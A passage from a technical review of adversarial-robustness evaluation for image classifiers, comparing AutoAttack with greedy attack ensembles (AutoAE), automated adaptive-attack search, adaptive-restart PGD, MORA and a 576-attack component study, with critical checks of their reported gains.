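They also don't ensure that the ensemble beats the best single attack at the same budget. Suppose the pool in the example also contains attack C, which fools 50 images in 75 steps, including the 30 that A fools in 25 steps. With a limit of 75 steps, AutoAE starts with A, which gains 1.2 images per step compared with 0.67 for C. After that, C would add only 20 images, or 0.27 per step, so AutoAE adds B at 0.3 and reaches the limit with 45 images fooled, compared with 50 for C alone. An evaluator can avoid this loss by also scoring every single attack at the full limit and keeping the best result.

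Liu and colleagues say that the 63% guarantee holds at any number of steps up to T, but their proof only covers T itself. Streeter and Golovin's version holds only at the steps where a greedy addition ends. For example, if A fools no images in its first 10 steps and another attack fools five in 10, AutoAE still starts with the 25-step run of A, so at step 10 it has fooled none when it could have fooled five.

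The speed guarantee may be useless on robust models. Streeter and Golovin note that the expected time can be infinite, and this happens for every ensemble if even one image survives every attack in the pool. The guaranteed limit, four times the lowest expected number of steps, is then infinite too. The guarantee becomes useful again if the evaluator counts only the images on which at least one attack in the pool succeeds.

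For a small pool, an evaluator may not need a greedy search. The l∞ pool in Liu and colleagues' tests has five attacks with eight possible step counts each. If a longer run of an attack always fools every image that a shorter run does, an ensemble needs at most one run of each attack. Each attack then has nine options, counting leaving it out, which gives 9⁵ = 59,049 possible ensembles. AutoAE can run every candidate in advance and store which images each one fools, so an evaluator could score all 59,049 ensembles from the stored results and find the best one exactly. The greedy method matters more for pools with dozens of attacks.

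### Why the proof doesn't work for chains

Streeter and Golovin's theory allows the order of actions to matter, so order alone doesn't rule out chains. But the theory requires that a sequence do at least as well as its opening or closing part would alone, and that an action never gain more late in the sequence than it would have earlier.

Chains can break both rules. Pooling the results of shorter chains, as Mao and colleagues do, stops a later attack from undoing an earlier success. But it doesn't restore diminishing returns, because a chain is meant to make the later attack more effective. For example, B might fool only 5 images from a clean start, but add 12 to A's total when it starts from A's output.

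A greedy search can then miss the best chain. Suppose attack A doesn't fool the model on any image by itself, but moves 40 images to points from which attack B succeeds. A adds nothing on its own, so the greedy search never adds it and never tests B after it. The genetic search tests whole chains, so it can find such a pair, but it isn't guaranteed to find a good chain.

### Building the ensembles

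Liu and colleagues used 11 candidate attacks: l∞ and l2 versions of APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on DLR, FAB, the CW attack and MultiTargeted, plus DDN for l2. Each attack had one starting point, and each ensemble had a limit of 1,000 steps. They built one ensemble for each norm, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an older adversarially trained model for that norm. The two models ranked 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards, so the tests would show whether an ensemble built on a weaker defence also works on stronger ones. Building the ensembles took about half as many GPU hours as the genetic search for chains.

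For l∞, AutoAE ran for seven rounds, and the clean-up left four attacks: APGD on cross-entropy for 32 steps, FAB for 63, APGD on DLR for 160 and MultiTargeted for 378. These total 633 steps, about an eighth of the 4,850 gradient evaluations that Mao and colleagues count for AutoAttack.

The true saving may be much smaller. Liu and colleagues took MultiTargeted from Mao and colleagues' code, and in Mao and colleagues' chains the step count applies to each of nine target classes. If it does here too, MultiTargeted's 378 steps take 3,402 gradient evaluations and the whole ensemble takes about 3,650, three-quarters of AutoAttack's total. AutoAE would then have favoured MultiTargeted, as Mao and colleagues' formula did.

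### Results on 45 defences

Liu and colleagues applied the two ensembles unchanged to 45 of the leading defences on RobustBench. The table shows how much lower robust accuracy was under the ensembles than under AutoAttack.

| Test | Defences | Lower than AutoAttack | Median gain (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 20 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 15 | 4 | 0.00 | 3.28 |
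| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

AutoAE tied with AutoAttack on the other 11. It did worse than a rival combination only once, on a model by Gowal and colleagues, where AutoAE left 62.79% robust accuracy and a chain found specifically for that model left 62.77%. On 29 defences, AutoAE left lower robust accuracy than any attack recorded on RobustBench.

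Most of these new best figures are tiny improvements. On the two most robust CIFAR-10 models under l∞, AutoAE lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures from 66.58% to 66.53% and from 65.88% to 65.83%, a net gain of five images out of 10,000 in each case. The extra adversarial examples are real, since the models are deterministic and each example can be checked. But as an estimate for new images of the same kind, a robust accuracy near 66% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.47 points, about ten times the 0.05-point improvement.

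The choice of images also affects results on ImageNet. When Liu and colleagues tested the same five models on all 50,000 images instead of RobustBench's 5,000, AutoAE's figures changed by 0.15 to 0.45 points, which is about the size of several of its gains over AutoAttack on ImageNet.

The gains seldom change how defences rank. Under AutoAE, two neighbouring pairs swap places. On CIFAR-10, a model by Zhang and colleagues drops from 59.64% to 59.18% and falls below one by Carmon and colleagues. On ImageNet, a model by Wong and colleagues drops from 26.24% to 24.80% and falls below one by Salman and colleagues.

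The largest gain, 3.28 points, is on an l2 model by Rice and colleagues. AutoAE and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.10 points on the other 14 l2 models, so this result needs an independent check.

Liu and colleagues report an even stranger result for an ensemble they built specifically for the most robust CIFAR-10 model under l∞. They say it lowered accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% for the general ensemble. To do that, it would have to fool the model on about 2,000 images where both the general ensemble and AutoAttack failed. Yet three of its four attacks are also in the general ensemble, and the fourth, the CW attack, uses a loss much like MultiTargeted's. An error in the perturbation limit or the choice of model seems more likely than a real improvement that large.

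### How far the results transfer

The ensembles clearly work on newer and stronger models than those used to build them. One of the 45 defences was probably not new to them, because the model ranked 14th in the l2 test appears to be the one used for construction. The results on the other 44 are still good evidence that a fixed ensemble transfers between similar kinds of defence. But, like the transferred chain, the ensembles include no gradient-free attack.

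Adversarial examples from AutoAE also transferred between models slightly better than those from AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues made examples on one CIFAR-10 defence and tested them on another, in six pairings. AutoAE's examples lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.6 points more than AutoAttack's. Examples from the genetic chains lowered accuracy less than AutoAttack's in every pairing.

The main test compares AutoAE only with other combinations, but Liu and colleagues also compare it with individual attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where AutoAE left the lowest accuracy. Croce and Hein's results allow a rough comparison with a single attack on Carmon and colleagues' model. Targeted APGD alone left 59.54% robust accuracy there with 900 gradient evaluations. AutoAE left 59.38%, fooling a net 16 more images, with either 633 evaluations or about 3,650, depending on how MultiTargeted's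 steps are counted. By the lower count, AutoAE did better with fewer evaluations, but by the higher count, targeted APGD might have closed the gap with a longer run or more restarts.

### A greedy search that can choose restarts

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar greedy search with a wider range of choices. Its attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, so they can be used to measure robustness at every perturbation size rather than at one ε. The search scores an ensemble by Cinà and colleagues' measure of optimality, averaged over 17 models. When the search lengthens a run, it counts only the added queries. In the earlier example, extending A from 25 to 100 steps would count as 75 steps, whereas AutoAE counts all 100.

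Scionis and colleagues then tested the ensembles on 13 other models, with 1,000 images each. For every norm and budget, the average score on these models was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the original 17. This test is stronger evidence of transfer than the evidence from AutoAE, because it covers four norms and the 13 models were not used to build the ensembles.

At the usual perturbation limits, AutoAE's ensembles were stronger than AutoAttack on average under l2 and l1, but slightly weaker under l∞. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the l2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more. The l1 ensemble matched or beat it on 10 models and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.6 points more. The l∞ ensemble beat AutoAttack on one model, tied on four and did worse on the rest, lowering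 robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 points less.

More computation doesn't explain the l2 result, since the ensemble still matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models with only 4,000 passes. AutoAttack uses about 9,700 on each image it fails to fool, more than twice as many. But the l2 pool includes several attacks that AutoAttack lacks, and one of them might have done as well alone. Scionis and colleagues don't compare the ensembles with a single attack given the same total number of passes.

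Their search does show what a greedy algorithm chooses when it can either restart an attack or add a different one. AutoAE can't use restarts, because it gives each attack one starting point and its clean-up would delete a restart as a duplicate. The theory allows them, since Streeter and Golovin show that repeated runs with fresh random seeds also have diminishing returns.

In Scionis and colleagues' l∞ ensembles, restarts take up 45% of the passes at a budget of 4,000, 70% at 8,000 and 73% at 12,000. The 8,000-pass ensemble contains the same attacks as the 4,000-pass one, and most of the additional budget goes to new starting points for the two versions of APGD. The l2 search allocates less to restarts, a third of the passes at its largest budget, and more to runs aimed at particular wrong classes. The search couldn't extend any run beyond 1,000 passes, so these figures compare restarts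 with other attacks but not with a longer single run.

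## Attacks adapted to the defence, compared with a fixed ensemble

AutoAttack, the transferred chain and AutoAE's ensembles all run unchanged on every model. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned for the defence under test, and may use a different loss function, a different search method or even an altered copy of the network. Two methods automate some of this tuning. One, from 2021, makes large gains on unusual defences, mostly by changing what the attack optimises. The other, from 2022, makes small gains on ordinary defences with a single attack that uses about a tenth of AutoAttack's computation.

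### Adapting attacks by hand

Experts first adapted attacks to individual defences by hand. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of all of them substantially below the published figures. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model. The developers of almost all thirteen had run their own adaptive evaluations, but a common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

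The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues kept as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss, and added complexity only when a simpler attack failed. They needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have broken every defence. They identify six themes, such as attacking the whole defence at once or concentrating on its one essential part, and none applies to more than seven of the thirteen defences.

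A larger attack budget may not help if the loss function is inconsistent, that is, if higher values don't always indicate a stronger attack. Even a perfect optimiser can fail with such a loss. For example, an attack that makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer may set off a detector that looks for overconfident answers. More steps or restarts would only raise the confidence further.

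Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because each one needs tuning to its defence.

### An automated search for adaptive attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automate part of the process. They collected techniques that experts reuse from one adaptive attack to the next, and wrote a program that searches through combinations of them. It makes three kinds of choice:

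- **Attacks.** The pool has eight, including PGD, APGD, FAB, Square and NES, which estimates gradients from queries. The search also sets details such as step counts and restarts.
- **Loss functions.** These include cross-entropy, DLR and the Carlini-Wagner margin (here called hinge loss). Another option pulls the image's logits towards those of a real image from a different class. Most losses can use either logits or probabilities.
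- **Changes to the network.** The search can delete any layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also apply BPDA to a layer, using either the identity function or a small trained network as the approximation.

The altered network only produces candidates. An image counts as a success if it also fools the original model.

The result, which Yao and colleagues call a sequence of attacks, is an ensemble rather than a chain, because each attack starts from the original image and the program keeps the first success.

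The search first tries each possible change to the network, using APGD on cross-entropy, and keeps the best. It then adds three attacks greedily, one per round, using only images on which no earlier attack has fooled the network. In each round, it tries 64 settings on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images and the best four on 400, then adds the attack that does best. It uses a statistical model of past trials to choose which settings to try next.

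The search sets a time limit of 0.5 to 3 seconds per image, depending on the size of the model, and rejects any attack that exceeds it, whereas AutoAE divides an attack's gain by the computation it uses. Each round runs 11,200 attacks on single images, and running the winner on the full test set takes at most 10,000 more. Yao and colleagues calculate that the search can take at most 4/3 of the time allowed for the finished attacks. In practice, it usually takes several times as long as running those attacks, probably because many of the winners run for much less than the limit.

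### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues compared their program with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 models, under l∞ limits of about 4/255 or 8/255. To keep the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for models that gradients can't pass through. The table shows the ten models on which the program lowered robust accuracy by at least 3 points. Times are in minutes for the whole test set. For models with a detector, the figures also account for the images the detector rejects.

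| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | Searched attacks (%) | AutoAttack time | Searched attacks' time | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen et al., detector | 6.17 | 3.04 | 21 | 13 | 80 |
| Guo et al., input transformations | 22.30 | 12.14 | 19 | 17 | 99 |
| Xiao et al., k-winners-take-all | 19.82 | 11.11 | 49 | 22 | 189 |
| The same with adversarial training, 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 | 157 | 2,280 | 1,548 |
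| The same with adversarial training, 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 95 | 146 | 828 |
| Stutz et al., detector | 77.64 | 26.87 | 101 | 205 | 659 |
| Grathwohl et al., plus image compression and reverse sigmoid | 15.27 | 5.24 | 261 | 79 | 746 |
| Wu et al., plus random rotation | 49.53 | 41.99 | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| Grathwohl et al., plus random rotation | 22.29 | 13.45 | 114 | 374 | 1,023 |
| Hu et al., detector | 6.25 | 3.07 | 110 | 56 | 502 |

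The two largest gains relied on a longer time limit or more attacks. On the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model, raising the limit to 30 seconds per image produced a 47-point gain, compared with 1.35 points under the normal limit. The longer attack ran for 38 hours, nearly 15 times as long as AutoAttack. On Stutz and colleagues' model, the 51-point gain used eight attacks instead of three, but three attacks still gained 38 points in 108 minutes, close to AutoAttack's 101 minutes.

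On five of the ten models, the searched attacks ran faster than AutoAttack and lowered accuracy 3 to 10 points further than AutoAttack did. Their advantage on those models can't come from a longer attack. It could come partly from the extra time spent on the search, which Yao and colleagues leave out of their speed comparison. With search time included, their method took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 models.

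On the other 14 models, the two methods performed almost equally. The searched attacks left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 11 models and higher on three. The median gain was about 0.05 percentage points, the largest gain was 0.68, and the largest loss was 0.37. Running the searched attacks on these models took 42 hours in total, compared with 89 for AutoAttack, but finding them took another 111 hours.

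These 14 include all five of the RobustBench models that Yao and colleagues selected. Those models improve on adversarial training without adding a new kind of defence, so an adaptive attack had little to exploit, and the attacks found by the search were mostly variants of APGD.

### How much came from combining attacks

Yao and colleagues didn't compare their three-attack ensembles with the best single attack in each. Their other results suggest that finding one attack that suits the defence mattered most.

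The 47-point gain came from NES, with no second or third attack. On other models, the later attacks often did nothing. When no candidate fooled the model on any of the remaining images, the search still had to pick one, and it sometimes added a weak attack such as FGSM more or less arbitrarily. Yao and colleagues describe the three attacks as partly redundant, because the result is competitive as long as one of them is strong.

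The ablations suggest that the choice of settings and losses also matters. On the nine models tested at 4/255 with the normal time limit, tuning a single attack from a pool of four left accuracy 5.5 points lower on average than the best of the same four at default settings, and nearly 18 points lower on one model. The tuned versions of PGD typically took more and larger steps, so some of this gain came from a larger compute budget. In a separate test, limiting the search to default losses left accuracy 3 points higher on average. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

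Changing the network mattered on fewer models, but on those it could greatly change the measured accuracy. Adding image compression and reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the model's output scores, seemed to raise Grathwohl and colleagues' model from about 5% robust accuracy to 15% under AutoAttack. When the search removed both layers to generate its adversarial examples, accuracy fell back to 5.24%, so the added defence had given almost no protection. On a model that encodes its input in discrete steps, using a small trained network instead of the identity function in BPDA lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 3.7%.

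Stutz and colleagues' model gives the best evidence for combining attacks. Going from three attacks to eight lowered its accuracy from 39.54% to 26.87%. The first three already included Square Attack and APGD, which Yao and colleagues found complementary. However, the eight attacks took twice as long to run, and there is no test of the best three with the same extra time.

On the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all model at 8/255, the search selected Square Attack three times, with different losses. This is close to restarting one attack, so the 3-point gain over AutoAttack, which runs Square once, is weak evidence that combining different attacks helps. Yao and colleagues had removed NES from the pool to see what else the search would find. In Tramèr and colleagues' earlier tests, NES alone had reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

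That model is one of three on which Yao and colleagues compare their program with hand-designed attacks. The hand-designed attack was also stronger on Hu and colleagues' model, leaving 0% compared with the program's 3.07%. On Stutz and colleagues' model, the eight attacks found by the search beat the developers' best combination, which had left 31.6%. So the search can replace some of an expert's trial and error but, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, it can't produce a technique missing from its pool.

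### Better starting points and fewer wasted steps

The second method changes where an attack starts and which images get more attempts. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats one PGD-style attack from several starting points, always using the margin loss.

They build on an existing way to vary the starting points, called ODI. Instead of adding only random noise to the pixels, ODI chooses a random weight w between −1 and 1 for each class and moves the image so that the weighted sum of its logits z rises:

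$$x \leftarrow \Pi\left(x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \sum_{k} w_k\, z_k(x)\right)\right)$$

A positive weight raises a class's logit and a negative one lowers it. After a few such steps, the ordinary attack begins.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues recorded which weights led to successful attacks and found a different bias on each model. On most models, successful starts lowered the correct class's logit and raised the logit of the wrong class the model ended up choosing. On a few models, they raised both logits, and on one they raised the correct class's logit and lowered the wrong class's. The researchers suspect gradient masking in these exceptions.

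Their method therefore uses random weights for the first start. It then adds up each class's weights from the successful attacks and records whether the total is positive or negative. On later starts, it draws the correct class's weight mostly from values with the same sign as that class's total, and gives one other class a weight of 0.8 or −0.8 to match the sign of its own total. The remaining weights stay random to keep the starts varied.

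The method also stops attacking images it seems unlikely to fool. Before each new start, it ranks the images by their current loss and drops those with the lowest. It drops none at first, then 10%, 20% and so on up to 97%, while the length of each run grows from 25 steps to 50. If the method never fooled any of 6,000 images, the first start would attack all of them for 25 steps, the sixth would attack 3,000 for 50 steps, and the tenth would attack 600.

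The aim is to fool the model on as many images as possible with a fixed total number of steps, and steps spent on a very hard image usually achieve nothing. The attack therefore drops such images, though this doesn't show that the model is robust on them. On five models, Liu, Cheng and colleagues found that images that eventually fooled the model tended to have higher losses, and that they rose in the loss ranking as the attack went on.

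### Accuracy and passes compared with AutoAttack

Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested 35 CIFAR-10 defences and 12 CIFAR-100 defences, and their method reduced robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did on every one. The median extra reduction was 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on CIFAR-100. The table shows a selection of these defences, with forward and backward passes in millions for the whole test set.

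| Model | AutoAttack (%) | Adaptive restarts (%) | AutoAttack: forward / backward | Adaptive restarts: forward / backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal et al., CIFAR-10 | 65.88 | 65.78 | 51.20 / 12.90 | 4.49 / 2.20 |
| Carmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 59.53 | 59.42 | 47.10 / 11.70 | 4.10 / 2.01 |
| Ding et al., CIFAR-10 | 41.51 | 41.27 | 33.30 / 8.60 | 3.17 / 1.66 |
| Atzmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 40.22 | 39.83 | 32.70 / 8.70 | 2.74 / 1.34 |
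| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 36.62 | 36.31 | 30.00 / 8.20 | 11.02 / 5.44 |
| Jin and Rinard, CIFAR-10 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 3.10 / 2.30 | 2.24 / 1.09 |
| Gowal et al., CIFAR-100 | 36.88 | 36.86 | 29.84 / 7.42 | 2.56 / 1.25 |
| Rice et al., CIFAR-100 | 18.95 | 18.90 | 15.28 / 4.00 | 1.64 / 0.80 |

On 31 of the 35 CIFAR-10 models, the method used about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and less than a fifth of its backward passes. The reduction in forward passes is larger because AutoAttack includes Square, which uses only forward passes. On the other four models, the method used about half as many passes in total as AutoAttack.

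On three of those four models, including Zhang and Wang's, the attack used about 1,500 backward passes per surviving image, compared with roughly 340 on most other models. Images on which the attack succeeded late don't seem enough to explain the difference. Liu, Cheng and colleagues say they used the same parameters throughout, but these three runs seem to have followed a longer schedule.

The method also beat Yao and colleagues' search by 0.03 to 0.10 points on the five RobustBench models that both tested, without searching separately for each model. It won a 2021 competition for attacks on defended models, ahead of 1,680 other teams.

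At least 15 of the 35 CIFAR-10 defences used to test the new method had also supplied the statistics behind its design, so the test wasn't independent. On 13 further adversarially trained models, for ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10 under l2, the method beat AutoAttack by at most 0.14 points and tied with it on one. It did at least as well as AutoAttack on the two MNIST models, even though it always uses gradients and AutoAttack's best component on most MNIST models had been Square, which is gradient-free.

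### Whether one well-budgeted method matches the ensemble

It does on ordinary adversarially trained models. A separate experiment shows that little of the method is needed. Liu, Cheng and colleagues ran several attacks for 500 steps per image each, split into five starts of 100 steps. The last row adds AutoAttack's results, apparently on the same models.

| Attack | Sridhar et al. | Huang et al. | Addepalli et al. | Zhang and Wang |
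|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 60.65 | 54.29 | 51.50 | 52.98 |
| PGD with ODI starts | 59.74 | 53.49 | 51.13 | 38.56 |
| The same with adaptive starts | 59.65 | 53.34 | 51.09 | 37.92 |
| The same, also dropping hard images | 59.51 | 53.26 | 51.00 | 36.75 |
| AutoAttack | 59.66 | 53.33 | 51.06 | 36.62 |

ODI, which isn't adaptive, accounts for most of the difference. Learning the starting directions adds 0.04 to 0.15 points on the first three models, and dropping hard images adds another 0.08 to 0.14. With adaptive starts alone, a single attack comes within 0.03 points of AutoAttack on those models, using about a tenth of AutoAttack's 4,850 gradient evaluations. This is stronger evidence than a tie at equal budgets would be, because the single attack uses far fewer evaluations.

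Plain PGD left Zhang and Wang's model with 52.98% accuracy, more than 14 points above the result with ODI starts. Poor starting points can therefore hide a model's weakness. As with the logit-pairing model on MNIST, plain PGD would be a misleading baseline for an ensemble.

The result doesn't carry over to every kind of defence. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) tested several attacks on defences that combine the outputs of three, five or eight networks. They covered four training methods and three ways of combining the outputs, giving 36 models. Liu, Cheng and colleagues' method was weaker than AutoAttack on 20 of these, stronger on 15 and equal on one. The largest gap in AutoAttack's favour was 13 points, on a five-network model that kept 33.43% accuracy under Liu, Cheng and colleagues' method and 20.24% under AutoAttack. Too few iterations are unlikely to be the cause, because Yu and colleagues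 list up to 12,000 for that method and up to 4,900 for AutoAttack.

AutoAttack wasn't the strongest attack there either, because Yu and colleagues' own attack, MORA, usually left lower accuracy. MORA exploits the structure of these defences. Training the networks to differ can make their gradients partly cancel when an attack adds them together, so MORA gives more weight to the networks whose outputs would change the combined answer most. With 500 iterations, it left lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 28 of the 36 models, and with 1,400 iterations, on 35. On one five-network model, 500 iterations of MORA left 17.45% accuracy, compared with 23.90% for AutoAttack and 25.11% for a chain found by genetic search. Yu and colleagues chose defences that suit MORA, but an attack's advantage on defences it suits is also the reason to adapt it.

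Adding adversarial training to one of these defences removed most of the differences between the attacks. As long as the model averaged its networks' probabilities or logits, AutoAttack, the genetic chain, the longer version of MORA and the method of Liu, Cheng and colleagues gave results within about a tenth of a point of each other.

### The case for and against a fixed test

These results weaken the claim that AutoAttack is the strongest available test, but researchers still need a standard test. If every paper uses its own attack, a defence may score a higher robust accuracy only because its developers attacked it less effectively. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined show how easily this happens, even when developers try to adapt the attack.

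Small changes to a test can affect measured accuracy more than the differences between methods do. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which shortened AutoAttack and left out one component, reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same baseline models. That is five times the median gain from adaptive restarts on CIFAR-10. Comparisons within the paper are fair because it used the shortened test on all its models, but its figures can't be added directly to the leaderboard.

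The results of an automated search also vary between runs. In three runs on Wu and colleagues' model, Yao and colleagues' program left robust accuracy at 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%. AutoAttack left it at 60.04%, so which method looks stronger depends on the run.

A fixed test also needs no tuning, so it is easy to apply in new settings. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* runs AutoAttack at four perturbation limits, from 1/255 to 8/255, to see how quickly its models lose accuracy. An attack that required tuning might have needed retuning at each limit.

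AutoAttack still catches mistakes when used as a minimum test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies fast adversarial training, which generates its training attacks in a single step. The paper's own method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. One of the older training methods it compares produced a model with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

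Passing a fixed test means much less when the defence has a detector, random components or layers that distort its gradients. AutoAttack left Stutz and colleagues' model with 77.64% accuracy, and attacks chosen for that model brought it below 27%. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) tests its own two-part defence more carefully. It adapts both AutoAttack and PGD to the entire defence, and averages PGD's gradients over the defence's randomness. PGD, the single attack, left the lower accuracy, so the paper reports that figure.

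The arguments about comparability and tuning support having a fixed test, but the test doesn't have to be an ensemble. Liu, Cheng and colleagues' method also runs with settings chosen in advance, and on ordinary adversarially trained models it would give slightly lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack with much less computation. The best argument for keeping several different attacks in the standard test is that nobody knows beforehand which one a new defence will block. Both methods failed badly on some of the models that combine several networks, but on the one where Liu, Cheng and colleagues' method fell 13 points short of the best attack tested, AutoAttack came within a point of it.

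## Measuring 576 attacks against the best of them all

Two studies tested pools much larger than AutoAttack's four attacks and measured how much the best single attacks miss that others in the pool find. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues built 576 attacks from the parts of eight known ones and compared each with the best result from any of the 576. AttackBench, which caps each attack at 2,000 forward and backward passes, makes a similar comparison for 102 existing implementations.

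### Attacks built from interchangeable parts

Sheatsley and colleagues divide a gradient attack into a "surface", which turns the model's gradients into a direction, and a "traveler", which moves the input in that direction. Each has three parts:

| Part | Belongs to | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Surface | Cross-entropy, CW, DLR, or none |
| Saliency map | Surface | From JSMA, from DeepFool, or none |
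| Norm that shapes each step | Surface | l0, l2 or l∞ |
| Random start | Traveler | On or off |
| Change of variables | Traveler | On or off |
| Optimiser | Traveler | Plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's, or FAB's |

Taking every combination gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm. Eight of the 576 corresponded to known attacks, and the other 568 were new.

An attack with no loss function follows the gradient of the correct class's logit. A saliency map merges the gradients of all the class scores into one direction, and two older attacks, JSMA and DeepFool, use different rules to do this. The l0 norm counts how many features have changed, so an l0 step alters only the feature with the largest gradient. The random start adds noise once, before the first step, and doesn't repeat the attack. The change of variables writes each pixel as (tanh w + 1)/2 and searches over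 w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

In these terms, PGD uses cross-entropy, no saliency map, l∞ steps, a random start and plain gradient steps.

An attack built from parts of other attacks runs once, keeps one result and uses one attack's budget, unlike several whole attacks run together. For example, by Sheatsley and colleagues' numbering, their strongest l0 attack on MNIST combines the DLR loss from AutoAttack, the Adam optimiser from the CW attack and the one-feature steps from JSMA. Any gain from mixing parts strengthens the best single attack, which makes it harder for an ensemble to beat.

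### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

The Pareto Ensemble Attack is the reference against which Sheatsley and colleagues score the 576 attacks. At each budget b, it takes the lowest accuracy that any one attack A achieves without exceeding b:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{PEA}}(b) = \min_{A}\,\{\mathrm{Acc}(x_A) : B(x_A) \le b\}, \qquad B(x_A) = \lVert \delta_A \rVert_p + \theta\, T(x_A)$$

Here x_A is the set of adversarial examples from attack A, δ_A is the change the attack made, T is the time it took, and θ is the weight on time. On a graph of accuracy against budget, the reference curve shows the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each budget. An attack's distance from the reference is the area between their curves, so an attack that is excellent at one budget and poor at the others has a large area and ranks low.

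The Pareto Ensemble Attack picks the best single attack for each budget, so despite its name, it doesn't pool successes on individual images. In the earlier example, attack A fooled 60 of 100 images and attack B fooled 50, with 42 in common. The Pareto Ensemble Attack would score 60 there, while an ensemble would score 68. It is an upper bound on any single attack in the pool, but a real ensemble could beat it.

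Nobody could run the Pareto Ensemble Attack within its own budget, because each point on the curve includes only the winning attack's time, and finding the winner means running all 576. A single attack could match the curve if it were the best at every budget, but none of the 576 was.

Setting θ to 0 gives the usual threat model, in which only the size of the change matters. Suppose attack A needs a change of 0.20 and takes 0.05 units of time, while attack B needs a change of 0.15 and takes 0.15 units. B is better at θ = 0, the two tie at θ = 0.5, where both total 0.225, and A is better at any higher value. The units of time are arbitrary, so no value of θ has a natural meaning, but varying it from 0 to 2 shows which rankings depend on speed. Attacks with a saliency map tend to rank lower as θ rises, because they need a gradient for every class.

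### Known attacks against the new ones

The experiments covered seven datasets. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 contain images, and the other four describe websites, network traffic or malware, with 41 to 58 features each. Sheatsley and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained models under l0, l2 and l∞, with about 20 values of θ for each norm. They gave every attack 1,000 steps, though most converged within 100, and reported the median of ten trials.

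On MNIST, they also measured the smallest change, on a normalised scale, at which each attack pushed accuracy below 1%:

| Norm | Best of the 192 attacks | Best known attack | Rank of the known attack | Reduction in the change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 0.10 | JSMA, 0.17 | 30 | 41% |
| l2 | 0.12 | CW, 0.24 | 69 | 50% |
| l∞ | 0.22 | APGD on DLR, 0.24 | 17 | 8% |

The gain is smallest under l∞, the norm for which researchers had already developed APGD and most of the other attacks in this report. The l0 and l2 gains are large, but each is the margin of the best of 192 candidates over a known attack. That candidate was chosen and scored in the same test, so it would probably do a little worse on new data.

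The 1% threshold also distorts the ranking. DeepFool and FAB never reached it, so they count as failures, even though they lowered accuracy steeply with almost no change to the images. Sheatsley and colleagues call both "clearly superior attacks" based on their curves. This is a good reason to measure the area under the whole curve. The versions they tested also differ from the original attacks. For example, their FAB omits the term that biases each forward step towards the original image.

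### What changed the rankings

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked all 576 attacks by area and then compared the rankings between settings.

Attacks that ranked highly under l0 often ranked poorly under l∞. The weight on time, θ, affected the rankings less consistently. Under l∞, the same attacks led at every value of θ, but under l0, counting time at all changed the rankings.

How much the dataset affected the attack rankings depended on the norm. Under l∞, the rankings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were almost identical, as were those on the two network-traffic datasets. Under l0, the rankings were similar across most datasets. The CIFAR-10 rankings didn't match those on any other dataset under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger images, which have 3,072 values each, compared with 784 for MNIST. An evaluator who chose an attack based on its MNIST results would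 therefore have little reason to expect it to lead on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training reversed the attack rankings most sharply. On MNIST under l2, with time ignored, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one.

To find out which parts help, Sheatsley and colleagues compared attacks that used different options for the same part. They tested 1,690 claims of the form "Adam is better than plain gradient steps on MNIST". On ordinary models, 1,536 results passed a strict test of statistical significance:

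| Part | Most successful option | Share of significant comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | 50% of 503 |
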